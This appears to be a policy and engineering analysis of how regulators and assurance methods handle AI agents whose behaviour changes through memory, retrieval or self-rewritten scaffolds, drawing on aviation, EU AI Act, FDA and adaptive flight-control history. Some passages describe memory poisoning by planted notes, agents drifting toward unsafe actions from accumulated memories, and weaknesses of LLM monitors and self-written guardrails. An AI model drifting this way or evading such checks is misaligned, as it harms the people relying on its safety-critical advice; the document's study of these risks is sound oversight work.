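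But pilots have to keep passing tests after they get their licence. To fly an airliner, a pilot also needs a *type rating*, a qualification for that type of aircraft, which requires special training and a test. In Europe a type rating lasts one year, and the pilot has to pass a proficiency check, normally in a simulator, to renew it. Airlines usually also check their pilots every six months. Examiners sample the pilot's performance, including in emergencies that rarely happen in service, rather than trying to find out everything the pilot has learned since the last check. A pilot who fails does not fly passengers again until further training has fixed the problem.

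Pilots are also individually accountable. Investigators can question them, and an authority can suspend their licences. The FAA rejects the comparison on this point. It states in its roadmap that AI "cannot be a copilot" and is not accountable for anything, and it holds the designer and maintainer responsible unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. The FAA adds that AI systems malfunction in notably different ways from people. A check designed around human mistakes could therefore miss important AI malfunctions.

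A company can take over legal responsibility, so accountability alone does not rule out treating agents like pilots. Shared memory is a bigger problem. Suppose each of 1,000 pilots has a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking up a certain dangerous habit in a year. On average one of them does, and a second pilot in the cockpit will very probably not have the same habit. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent write to one memory, and each has the same small chance of storing a bad lesson. The probability that at least one does so is

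1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%,

and all 1,000 copies can then retrieve it. A second copy assigned to check the first may read the same note and agree.

Pilots also share lessons through manuals and training courses, but people review that material before it reaches the whole fleet. An agent's note may have no reviewer. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites work in which biased judgements in shared records spread to later agents. That work found no safe level of contamination, even with an idealised process for consolidating the memory.

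The interval between checks would also have to be much shorter, because 1,000 copies doing 40 jobs a day each would complete about 7.3 million jobs in six months. But agents are much easier to check. A tester can copy an agent, ask it 3,000 questions overnight and restore an earlier memory if the results are bad, none of which is possible with a pilot. The comparison is therefore a good argument for frequent checks, similar to the "recurrent certification" that the FAA mentions for learning AI, but not for approving a changing agent once and leaving it alone.

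### A verdict for each mechanism

The table applies the three tests of learning to each mechanism. The last column gives the argument's result, which is a judgement about the FAA's reason, not a ruling by the agency. That result assumes the agent is already in service and nobody retests it after the change.

| Mechanism | Weights test | Adaptation test | Performance test | Does the reason for the freeze apply? |
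|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Not learning | Learning within the session, if the context changes how the agent does the task | Learning, if examples or feedback improve results | Yes, until the scaffold discards the context |
| Retrieval from a store that the agent cannot edit | Not learning | Not learning if people control the store; unclear for the open web | Usually not learning, because others supply the new information | Yes, if new documents can change answers |
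| Persistent memory | Not learning | Learning, if notes change later responses | Learning, if the notes improve results | Yes, and the effect lasts |
| Self-modifying scaffold | Not learning, unless the new code trains a model | Learning | Learning, if the changes improve results | Yes, and rules on software changes also apply |

The last row has an exception because an agent that can rewrite its own code could add and train a correction matrix like the runway detector's. The agent would then be learning online even by the narrowest definition, although a checksum of the original weights file would still match.

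Changing the documents a system retrieves is the clearest example of a change that is not learning but still makes the test results out of date. Calling every such change learning would hide the difference between an airline replacing a page that the system retrieves and an agent selecting what to store in its own memory.

A maintenance agent with frozen weights therefore doesn't learn from its context if it looks up a limit in a controlled manual and forgets the session afterwards. It is much harder to deny that the agent learns if it keeps notes on which repairs could wait and uses them to answer the next technician.

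## When a change requires a new approval: what current rules would catch

An airline that decides its note-keeping agent learns still has to work out whether anyone must approve the agent again. Most safety rules require a new assessment after a particular event, such as a design change or a new intended purpose. An agent's behaviour can change a lot without any such event.

### Changes to an aircraft's design

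Part 21 of Europe's aviation rules requires a manufacturer with a type certificate, the approval for an aircraft design, to classify each later change to that design as minor or major. The UK CAA's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate*, the British version of the rule, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The FAA uses almost the same test.

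The classification only determines the approval route. Minor changes also need approval, although an approved design organisation can usually grant it itself. The first question is therefore whether something is a change to the design at all.

The maintenance agent is outside Part 21 because it is not part of an aircraft. It is used under the rules for maintenance organisations, which require technicians to work from current approved data, whatever tool they use to find it. But suppose a manufacturer installs a similar agent in the cockpit to advise the crew whether a fault message needs attention before the next flight.

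If this agent rewrote its own code, the case would be easy, because installed software is part of the approved design. Where a failure could have serious effects, EASA's guidance has long treated new executable code at the two most critical software levels as a major change. It makes an exception if the change only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. An adaptive controller whose settings stay within tested limits fits that exception well, but a new workflow doesn't.

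It is harder to say whether a new note in the agent's memory changes the design, because the wording of the rule supports either answer. The manufacturer could describe the memory in the approved design as a store that fills up in use. Adding a note would then not change the design, just as recording another landing doesn't change the design of a landing counter. An authority could answer that engineers have verified what the counter does at every value, but nobody has verified what the agent does with every possible note.

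Treating every note as a design change would be unworkable for the same reason the FAA gives about learning AI, which is that there would be too many versions to approve one by one. An authority would more likely reject such a memory at the first approval or limit what it may contain.

Classifying notes one at a time could also give the wrong answer. Suppose each note raises the chance that the agent recommends postponing a repair by 0.1 percentage points. No single note has an appreciable effect, but 300 of them raise the chance by 30 percentage points. The test only works if the manufacturer compares the agent with the approved version rather than with yesterday's. The UK CAA's guidance on classification, *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*, tells engineers to consider how a change in one discipline affects others, such as the effect of a system on the structure.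 Engineers can usually trace such effects from one part to the next, but they can't trace the effects of notes this way.

Current rules partly cover retrieval, because they control the documents. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* treats most stand-alone revisions of maintenance instructions as straightforward, needing no extra work to show compliance. The manufacturer still has to manage them through a process that EASA accepts, and some revisions, such as those to instructions on electrical wiring, may need extra work. A new torque range in a manual would therefore go through a controlled process, but that process checks whether the instruction is right for the technician who reads it, not how a language model will use it.

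In-context learning within a session would trigger nothing, since it leaves the design as it was.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's AI Act has its own trigger for a new assessment, but that trigger does not apply directly to aircraft. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to civil aviation, which the Act leaves mostly to aviation law. Article 108 (as published on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's pending proposal on trustworthy AI responds to those requirements.

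The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, adds the same instruction to seven more articles of aviation law. It also states that the Commission should not interfere with aviation's existing procedures for assessing conformity.

Article 108 passes on the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include accuracy, human oversight and the control of feedback loops. It does not pass on the definition of a "substantial modification" or the duty to repeat an assessment after one, because both are outside that section. An aircraft manufacturer therefore still looks to Part 21 to find out whether a change needs approval, even if aviation law adopts the Act's requirements on what the system must do.

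The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, even if it would otherwise be excluded. The manufacturer therefore could not take the cockpit agent out of the category just by calling it a convenience.

### Substantial modification

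Recruitment is a simpler test of the Act's own trigger, because the Act classes it as high-risk and will apply to it directly. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants. The agent keeps notes on which of its recommendations managers accepted, and reads those notes when it ranks the next group.

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt, and Nannini and colleagues read this phrase as covering memory. The phrase only helps to decide whether the Act covers a system, and does not trigger a new assessment. Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can also be an AI system.

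The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page in its online edition of the Act, defines a substantial modification in point 23. It is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using the system. The Omnibus did not change either provision.

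The definition doesn't mention weights or specify who has to make the change, so an agent's own notes could qualify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, supports a broad reading. It lists external tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance. The list doesn't name memory, and it has no legal force because it is a proposal for guidelines that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing in June 2026.

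One of CERRE's examples still resembles a change in an agent's memory. A personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change how a recruiting system weighs different qualities, and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. CERRE observes that the risks may shift even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. The recruiting agent's notes could shift a ranking in the same way, without anyone in the department deciding on it.

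A rewritten scaffold is the clearest case of a change that current rules would catch. Recital 128, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, gives a change of "operating system or software architecture" as an example of one that may affect compliance.

A substantial modification may not require a provider to repeat every test. CERRE explains that the concept comes from EU product law, where the Commission's guidance does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. This guidance is hard to rely on when an agent's memory changes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, notes from harmless tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful ones, so a provider could not safely assume that notes about one subject leave the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

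CERRE also describes a case in which no single system changes enough to require a new approval. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation is for each patient, and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's risk score, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients to avoid false alarms. The first vendor then recalibrates its model under a plan that the original assessment covered. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but they now mean something slightly different. The alarm system, though unchanged, may now be working outside the range of inputs that its own vendor validated, and could miss patients who are getting worse.

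This problem is worse when agents read each other's records, because one agent's notes can reach another even if neither vendor planned a connection.

### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43, changes to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" in service, and to their performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. EASA's guidance does not cover online learning, so the Act is more permissive on this point.

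Suppose the recruiting company documents that its agent may keep up to 500 notes and will shortlist older applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for younger ones. After six months, the agent shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 27% of older ones, a ratio of 90%, which is within the limit. After a year, the rate for older applicants has fallen to 21%, while the rate for younger ones is still 30%, so the ratio is 70%. The agent still has fewer than 500 notes and its vendor has changed nothing, but its performance is now outside the documented limits. On CERRE's reading, the allowance no longer applies, because learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

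A provider could not avoid this with a very general description, such as that the agent "will adapt to its users", because the allowance covers changes in performance that the provider has determined in advance, and this description determines none. However, CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but leaves fewer changes to assess later.

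The Act does not make clear whether an agent with frozen weights "continues to learn". Article 3 defines training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", and input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. A stored note is input data by these definitions, which suggests that the agent is only responding to input. Recital 128, however, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description doesn't depend on parameters, and it fits a memory that changes how the agent ranks people. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Recital 128 does not conflict with Article 3 here, because Article 3 does not define learning.

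The wording of the Omnibus suggests that lawmakers thought some agentic systems could learn from their environment. Its new list of technology codes, which authorities use to record what each assessment body is competent to assess, has one code for systems that "learn from their environment" and another that includes agentic AI. The first code excludes anything covered by the second, which would be unnecessary if no agentic system could learn this way. But the codes classify assessment bodies by expertise and do not determine what counts as learning elsewhere in the Act.

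A provider may have a reason to say that its agent does not learn. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The customer-service agent whose refunds produced more records of refunds had this kind of loop. If its provider could establish that the agent was not learning, the duty would not apply. The provider would lose little by giving up the exemption for "pre-determined" changes to learning systems, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns. "Foreseen" may be an easier condition to meet than "pre-determined", though a court could treat them as the same.

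Other parts of Article 15 limit the benefit of this argument. All high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a weakness to alter a system's outputs, which would cover an attacker who plants a false note. So a provider whose agent becomes less accurate because of its notes has a compliance problem, whatever it calls the notes.

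None of these duties applies to the recruiting agent yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if there are later "significant changes in their designs", although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruiting agent that a private company bought in November 2027 could accumulate notes for years. Unless those notes count as a change of design, which would be hard to argue, the high-risk requirements would never apply to it.

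### Why a compute threshold misses memory

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most agents. A company that modifies someone else's model may legally become its provider and take on some of the duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training computation as a sign of such a change.

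For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. We can compare this with everything the maintenance agent does in a year. Running a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 2 × N × T

operations, where *N* is the number of weights it uses and *T* is the number of tokens it reads and writes. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights, the agent handles 40 jobs a day, and each job takes 11,000 tokens. That makes 14,600 jobs and about 160 million tokens, so

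C ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹.

The computation for a full year of work, including every note, would come to about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The guidelines wouldn't count even that, because it is used to run the model and the threshold covers only training. The counted amount is therefore zero, even if the notes lead the agent to approve every worn tyre.

The threshold also misses most retraining. Fine-tuning the same model takes about six operations per weight per token, so ten million tokens of new examples would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/550,000 of the threshold. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. In one case, fine-tuning on a narrow set of insecure code was enough to make a model hostile on unrelated subjects.

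The guidelines are meant to decide which companies have the duties of a model provider, so it would be unfair to blame them for this. A threshold is easy to check, and a low one would burden thousands of small firms that make minor adjustments. Memory changes the system around the model, so it would seem to fall under the Act's rules on systems, but those rules are hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. CERRE points out that such assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a later version with.

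An assistant can become high-risk if a person or company gives it a high-risk purpose, such as filtering job applicants, and whoever does so becomes the provider. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. A general office agent with access to personnel files might, for example, start ranking candidates by itself without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

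The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, comes closer to catching changes around the model. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to the most advanced capabilities. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model and update the report if their reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. Examples of changes that could undermine those reasons include further training, access to additional tools, more computation when the model is used, and a material change in how systems integrate the model. For their most capable models, the companies also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

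A new scaffold or tool could clearly require an update under this wording. Accumulated memory could too, if it materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. But the memory builds up in the systems of thousands of customers, each with different notes, and the company that wrote the report may never see those notes. Also, the code is about risks on the scale of society, so one airline's agent could become careless about tyres without affecting the report.

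### Predetermined plans for medical devices

American medical device law has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Normally a manufacturer must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the agency authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

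The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, calls for a plan in which the manufacturer lists the specific modifications it intends to make, sets out a protocol for each, and assesses their benefits and risks, individually and in combination. Each protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage new data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks, and release the update. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests goes back to the normal route.

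An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications, before the law had a separate provision for such plans. Such a plan suits this kind of device because the task stays the same from one version to the next. If a new version is meant to recognise good pictures more reliably, the manufacturer can test it on a fixed set of scans before any hospital uses it.

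The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for changes that differ between hospitals, so in principle a plan could cover an agent's memory. But the plan has to list the modifications, and "The agent will store lessons from consultations" describes only a mechanism. The content of each lesson is unknown until the agent writes it. Changes also have to be tested before release, while a typical agent can use a note in its next session. A manufacturer could hold new notes back, test them in batches and release those that passed. The agent would then no longer learn from one patient to the next, but its updates would fit the existing procedure.

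Generative devices are also hard to test, because their outputs are open-ended text with no single correct answer. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to these devices, and in November 2025 it considered those for mental health. The committee's advice does not change the rules, so a manufacturer of a generative device with memory would still have to persuade the agency that its plan was specific enough.

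### Developers' own triggers

The companies that build the most capable models also have internal rules on when to test a model again. These rules, which the companies can rewrite at any time, cover dangers such as help with biological weapons. In the 2025 versions, companies define what triggers a new test in quite different ways.

Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. A second trigger was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. The company used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. A calendar trigger is crude, but unlike a compute threshold it doesn't depend on noticing what has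 changed, so it could cover a series of better scaffolds without anyone having to judge each one.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered agentic systems that substantially advanced what AI could do, including important ones used only inside the company. It also covered changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as significant new features, if they meant an earlier report no longer reasonably applied. Adding a memory feature to a product could meet this condition, but saving more notes to a customer's memory almost certainly would not, because the feature itself would not have changed since release.

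Google DeepMind's February 2025 version relied on regular tests meant to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level of capability. The company aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding, so that the results would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. This is better than testing a bare model, but it covers only scaffolds that exist or that the testers can imagine, and an agent that rewrites its own code may produce a different one.

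Developers publish many of their test results in a *system card*, a report released with a model. It describes the model on a particular date. Six months later, a customer's agent may run on the same weights with a memory that did not exist during the tests. To describe that agent's current behaviour, the developer would have to test the model with whole histories of accumulated memory and report the results.

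### The rules and the four mechanisms

The table shows whether each rule would require a new assessment if only the mechanism in the column heading changed the agent's behaviour. "Unclear" means the rule's wording supports more than one answer. The Part 21 row assumes the agent is installed in an aircraft, and the AI Act row assumes the agent is a high-risk system and the postponed requirements have taken effect.

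| Rule | In-context learning | Retrieval | Persistent memory | Self-modifying scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 21, changes to a design | No | Not for the agent; the manufacturer controls its own manual revisions | Unclear; depends on whether notes are part of the design | Yes, if the code is part of the approved design |
| AI Act, substantial modification | Unlikely, because the provider will have foreseen ordinary sessions | Yes for an unforeseen new source that affects compliance; unclear for new pages in an existing one | Unclear; probably yes if performance leaves the documented limits | Yes, if unforeseen and compliance is affected |
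| Commission guidelines, one third of training compute | No | No | No | No, unless the new code retrains the model on a huge scale |
| Code of Practice, updated model report | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear; only if the risk changes materially | Yes, if new tools or integrations materially change the risk |
| FDA rules on device changes | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear; a plan could cover it if specific enough | Yes, if safety or effectiveness could be significantly affected and no plan covers the change |
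| Developers' frameworks of 2025 | No | Unclear; possibly as a new feature | Unclear; possibly when the feature is added, but not for later notes | Unclear; yes if capability rises substantially |

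## How a system that keeps changing could be assured

Rules can require a new assessment of an agent whose memory has changed, but someone still has to produce the evidence for that assessment. Aviation engineers first faced this problem in the late 1950s, with flight control systems that adjusted themselves in the air. Their experience, which includes a fatal accident, is a useful precedent.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

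On its highest flights, the X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft climbed almost out of the atmosphere, where its tail surfaces had hardly any effect, and then descended into thicker air, where they had a strong effect. No single controller setting was ideal for both conditions, so one of the three X-15s had a controller that adjusted its own settings.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's adaptive controller worked. The controller compared the aircraft's actual rotation with the rotation the pilot had asked for, and moved the tail in proportion to the difference, by a factor called the gain. It raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and held the oscillation below a set level. If thin air cut the tail's effect to a tenth, for example, a gain ten times higher would restore the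 normal response. But if the aircraft then reached thick air before the gain came down, the response would be ten times too strong.

Over 65 flights, the controller proved reliable, and NASA considered it better than a fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. It also didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. However, the gain was not at its ideal value most of the time. Slack in the control linkages could hide the oscillation that the gain computer relied on, so the gain stayed too high during descent. Large commands from the pilot could also make the computer set the wrong gain. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll, and on two flights correcting pitch used so much of their movement that the pilot briefly had no control over roll.

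On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The trouble began when a high-voltage part in the motor of an experiment on the wing arced in the thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electronics (NASA, 2015). The experiment had flown before without incident, but only at lower altitudes.

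The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then diving upside down. The controller began to oscillate and prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

The controller was only one of several causes. Ground staff did not tell Adams about faults they could see, and a modified cockpit instrument did not show which mode it was in. Engineers had known about the oscillation but considered it harmless in isolation.

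Dydek and colleagues recreated the flight in a 2008 simulation, modeling the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effect in one tail surface. The original controller failed, but a modern adaptive one recovered. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers, which is too much to infer from one simulated failure. Their simulation also could not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin, and the real controller did the most damage after that recovery.

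### Neural networks that learned in flight

In early 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight computer froze the left half of the horizontal tail to simulate a failure. A pitch command then produced only half the normal pitching and a lot of unwanted roll. The networks had to restore the normal response by adjusting their weights, which they could do 80 times a second.

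This was online learning even by the weights test, so NASA limited it in several ways, which Bosworth describes in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*. The learning program ran on its own processor, while the control laws ran on a computer with four redundant channels and software built to a higher standard. A limiter kept the networks' commands inside a window that could move only slowly. If a command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or left a wider fixed range, the aircraft went back to its conventional controller. Each weight also had a maximum size, and the networks ignored errors below a threshold so that they would not keep adapting to trivial ones.

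Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Pitch control generally improved, and in one case the networks cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But one pilot had a side-to-side oscillation in two of three tests with the networks on, and rated fine control in roll at 7. Without the networks, that pilot had rated fine control at 4 and 3 for the same failures.

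Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight, which the pitch network had learned in order to reduce the unwanted coupling between roll and pitch. A larger value for a weight in the roll network would have cancelled the side effect, but that weight did not change because the roll errors stayed below the threshold for learning, even during the oscillation. The threshold, which NASA had added for safety, therefore stopped the system from correcting the side effect. Lowering it would have helped here but could have made the networks too sensitive elsewhere.

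The pilots also adapted. One pilot's rating of the frozen tail for fine control improved from 5 at first to 3 on a later day, without help from the networks. Part of an apparent improvement can therefore come from the user, which matters when technicians using an assistant learn how to phrase their questions.

### Why certification stalled

No adaptive flight controller had FAA certification in 2008, and that was still true in 2024. Jacklin examined the reasons in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), dividing the guidance in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, into 25 items. Nineteen were no harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for any other. The other six, which mostly concern writing requirements and planning tests, are harder to satisfy because engineers must say what the controller should do after damage that nobody has specified.

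Aircraft manufacturers have a conventional alternative called gain scheduling. Engineers work out a separate fixed setting for each of many flight conditions, test them all, and program the computer to select the right one. The aircraft's response changes in flight, but the computer uses only settings that engineers have already tested.

Later studies found the same obstacle. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, point out that engineers seeking certification are expected to specify and verify all of a system's correct behaviour before it operates. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* traces the difficulty to requirements-based testing, which assumes that software does not adapt. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy,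 found that how to assure a system depends too much on the type of adaptation for one general rule to work. They recommend starting with the whole system rather than its software.

Those controllers adjusted a few dozen numbers at most, whereas a language-model agent can change its behaviour with any sentence it writes to its memory. The methods below therefore work best where the agent's memory can be made to resemble a controller's.

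### One tyre and two notes

Suppose an airline's maintenance assistant keeps notes on each aircraft. A tyre must come off before its tread falls below 1 millimetre, and a typical tyre loses 0.05 mm per landing. One evening a technician measures 1.3 mm on an aircraft's left tyre and asks whether it can stay on for tomorrow's four landings. At the typical rate it would finish with

1.3 − 4 × 0.05 = 1.1 mm,

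so the answer would be yes.

The assistant has two notes about this aircraft. The first correctly records that the left tyre loses 0.1 mm per landing, so it would finish at 0.9 mm and must come off tonight. The second is a remark that the tyre "has been fine for an extra day". The first note makes the assistant safer than it would be without a memory, but the second could make it more dangerous. A good strategy would keep the first and neutralise the second.

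### Removing the memory

The simplest strategy is to prevent lasting changes to the system. The scaffold discards the context after each session, the agent has no memory, its code is read-only, and it retrieves documents only from a fixed, numbered version of a collection. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* explains that resetting a static agent clears the effects of an attack that would otherwise persist. A reset also clears bad lessons that the agent picks up without any attacker.

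This covers persistent memory and self-modification completely, as long as nothing the agent writes elsewhere, such as in the logbook, re-enters a later context. It also makes retrieval testable one edition at a time. In-context learning remains, but only until the session ends.

For the worn tyre, however, the reset removes both notes, so the assistant uses the typical rate and approves a tyre that will finish the next day below the limit. Forgetting is therefore not always the cautious choice. The airline could fix this by writing a cautious rate of 0.1 mm per landing into the approved manual for all tyres. A typical tyre would then have to come off at 1.4 mm instead of 1.2 mm, which is four landings, or one day, too early. This fixed rule wastes little tyre life because wear rates differ by only a factor of two, but a similar rule could waste much more of the life of parts whose condition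 varies more.

In a less drastic version, modelled on gain scheduling, engineers could prepare a fixed set of notes for each aircraft, test the assistant with every set, and have ordinary code load the right one. The assistant would behave differently on different aircraft without writing anything itself.

### Reviewing every change

The airline could instead let the assistant propose notes but keep them out of its memory until someone checks them. Each accepted batch becomes a new version of the memory, which must pass a regression test before release, and the airline keeps the previous version in case it needs to revert. This is configuration control, which aviation already applies to software and, in a different form, to navigation data.

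An engineer would probably accept the wear rate after comparing it with the measurements, and reject the remark about the extra day. If the assistant writes 40 notes a day and each takes three minutes to check, an engineer will spend two hours a day on the review. Checking notes individually can also miss problems that can't be seen in any single note. Records of ordinary, harmless work have made agents less safe when enough of them accumulated, so the batch also needs a test of the whole assistant.

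Researchers have directly measured the effect of auditing on tools. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes its own guardrail tools, which are small programs that check an agent's planned actions for a particular kind of danger. When a new danger appears, a language model writes a tool for it, and the system combines it with similar tools from its library. A separate auditing agent then examines the result, and the system repairs tools that fail.

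The audit was needed because, on average, more than 20% of the tools that DeepSeek and GPT-4o first produced had security weaknesses, as did 50% of GPT-4o's tools for household and other connected devices. After auditing, the share of risky tools fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tools. These tools were written to improve safety, so a developer can't exempt an agent's changes from review just because their purpose is protective.

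The remaining 8.20% is still about one tool in twelve, and a missed flaw would spread because the system reused existing tools in more than half of cases on average. Another language model judged the tools against ten known types of software weakness, and it may have overlooked some of the same faults as the auditor. Notes are even harder to audit because there is no comparable list of weaknesses for them. Reminding the model to be careful is a poor substitute for keeping bad notes out. In the misevolution study, telling agents to treat memories only as references still left about half of the responses unsafe.

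Regression tests have a statistical problem of their own when changes keep coming. Suppose the airline releases a new version only if it answers 3,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake. A version that makes such mistakes 0.1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing. If an agent proposes 50 versions that bad, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

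The airline can prevent this by dividing one 5% allowance among all future tests. It could give test number *k* a share of

0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The shares add up to no more than 5% however many tests there are, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … approaches 1. The first test needs about 3,700 questions without a mistake, and the fiftieth about 10,800. With weekly releases, the airline would reach the fiftieth test near the end of the first year, so the number of questions grows slowly enough to be practical.

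Each test also needs fresh questions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, for example, did worse on the full set of exercises than on those used in its search.

Configuration control works best for rewritten scaffolds, because engineers can read the code and compare versions. It also suits memory and controlled documents, but it does little to control in-context learning, since nobody can review a conversation before the model responds to it.

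### Limiting what a change can do

Another approach is to verify a simpler system around the part that changes, rather than that part itself. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*. The standards body ASTM International describes the method for aircraft in its standard F3269. A monitor continually compares the complex function's commands, or the state of the aircraft, with declared limits. If either crosses a limit, a switch transfers control to a simple backup. The monitor, switch and backup have to be trustworthy, but the complex function can be one that nobody knows how to certify.

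The limit has to leave enough room for the backup to work. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 500 feet and is descending at 50 feet per second. If the monitor and the switch take half a second and the backup needs 200 feet to level off, the switch must act by

500 + 0.5 × 50 + 200 = 725 feet.

A lower trigger would detect the danger correctly but too late.

NASA's F-15 shows both the value of this method and its main weakness. The conventional controller was always available, so NASA could fly networks whose behaviour it could not fully predict. Bosworth reports that only very aggressive pilot inputs caused safety disengagements. But the limits did not prevent the side-to-side oscillation, because nobody had defined a limit for it.

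In the tyre example, the scaffold could make the assistant choose between "keep", "replace" and "ask an engineer". Whenever it chose "keep", conventional code would calculate the tread left after the next day's landings and change the answer to "replace" if the result was below 1 mm. The code must not take the wear rate from the assistant's notes unless someone has checked them. With the cautious rate of 0.1 mm, the code calculates 0.9 mm and blocks the approval, whatever the assistant has read about extra days. This protection covers all four mechanisms because the calculation does not depend on why the assistant's answer changed.

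The main objection to run-time assurance is that many answers contain nothing a monitor can check by calculation. If the technician asks whether an odd noise from the wheel matters, the assistant may reply with a paragraph of advice, and no simple program can tell whether the advice is safe. The airline could use another language model as the monitor, but that monitor would be as hard to verify as the assistant.

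Yang and colleagues' results suggest how well flexible checks work. EVOLVE's F1 scores, which combine the share of dangers a check finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, were between 0.86 and 0.92. A score of 0.9 could mean that the check misses one danger in ten and that one in ten of its alarms is false. EVOLVE did much better than the competing methods, but it is far less reliable than a backup for a serious failure is expected to be in aviation.

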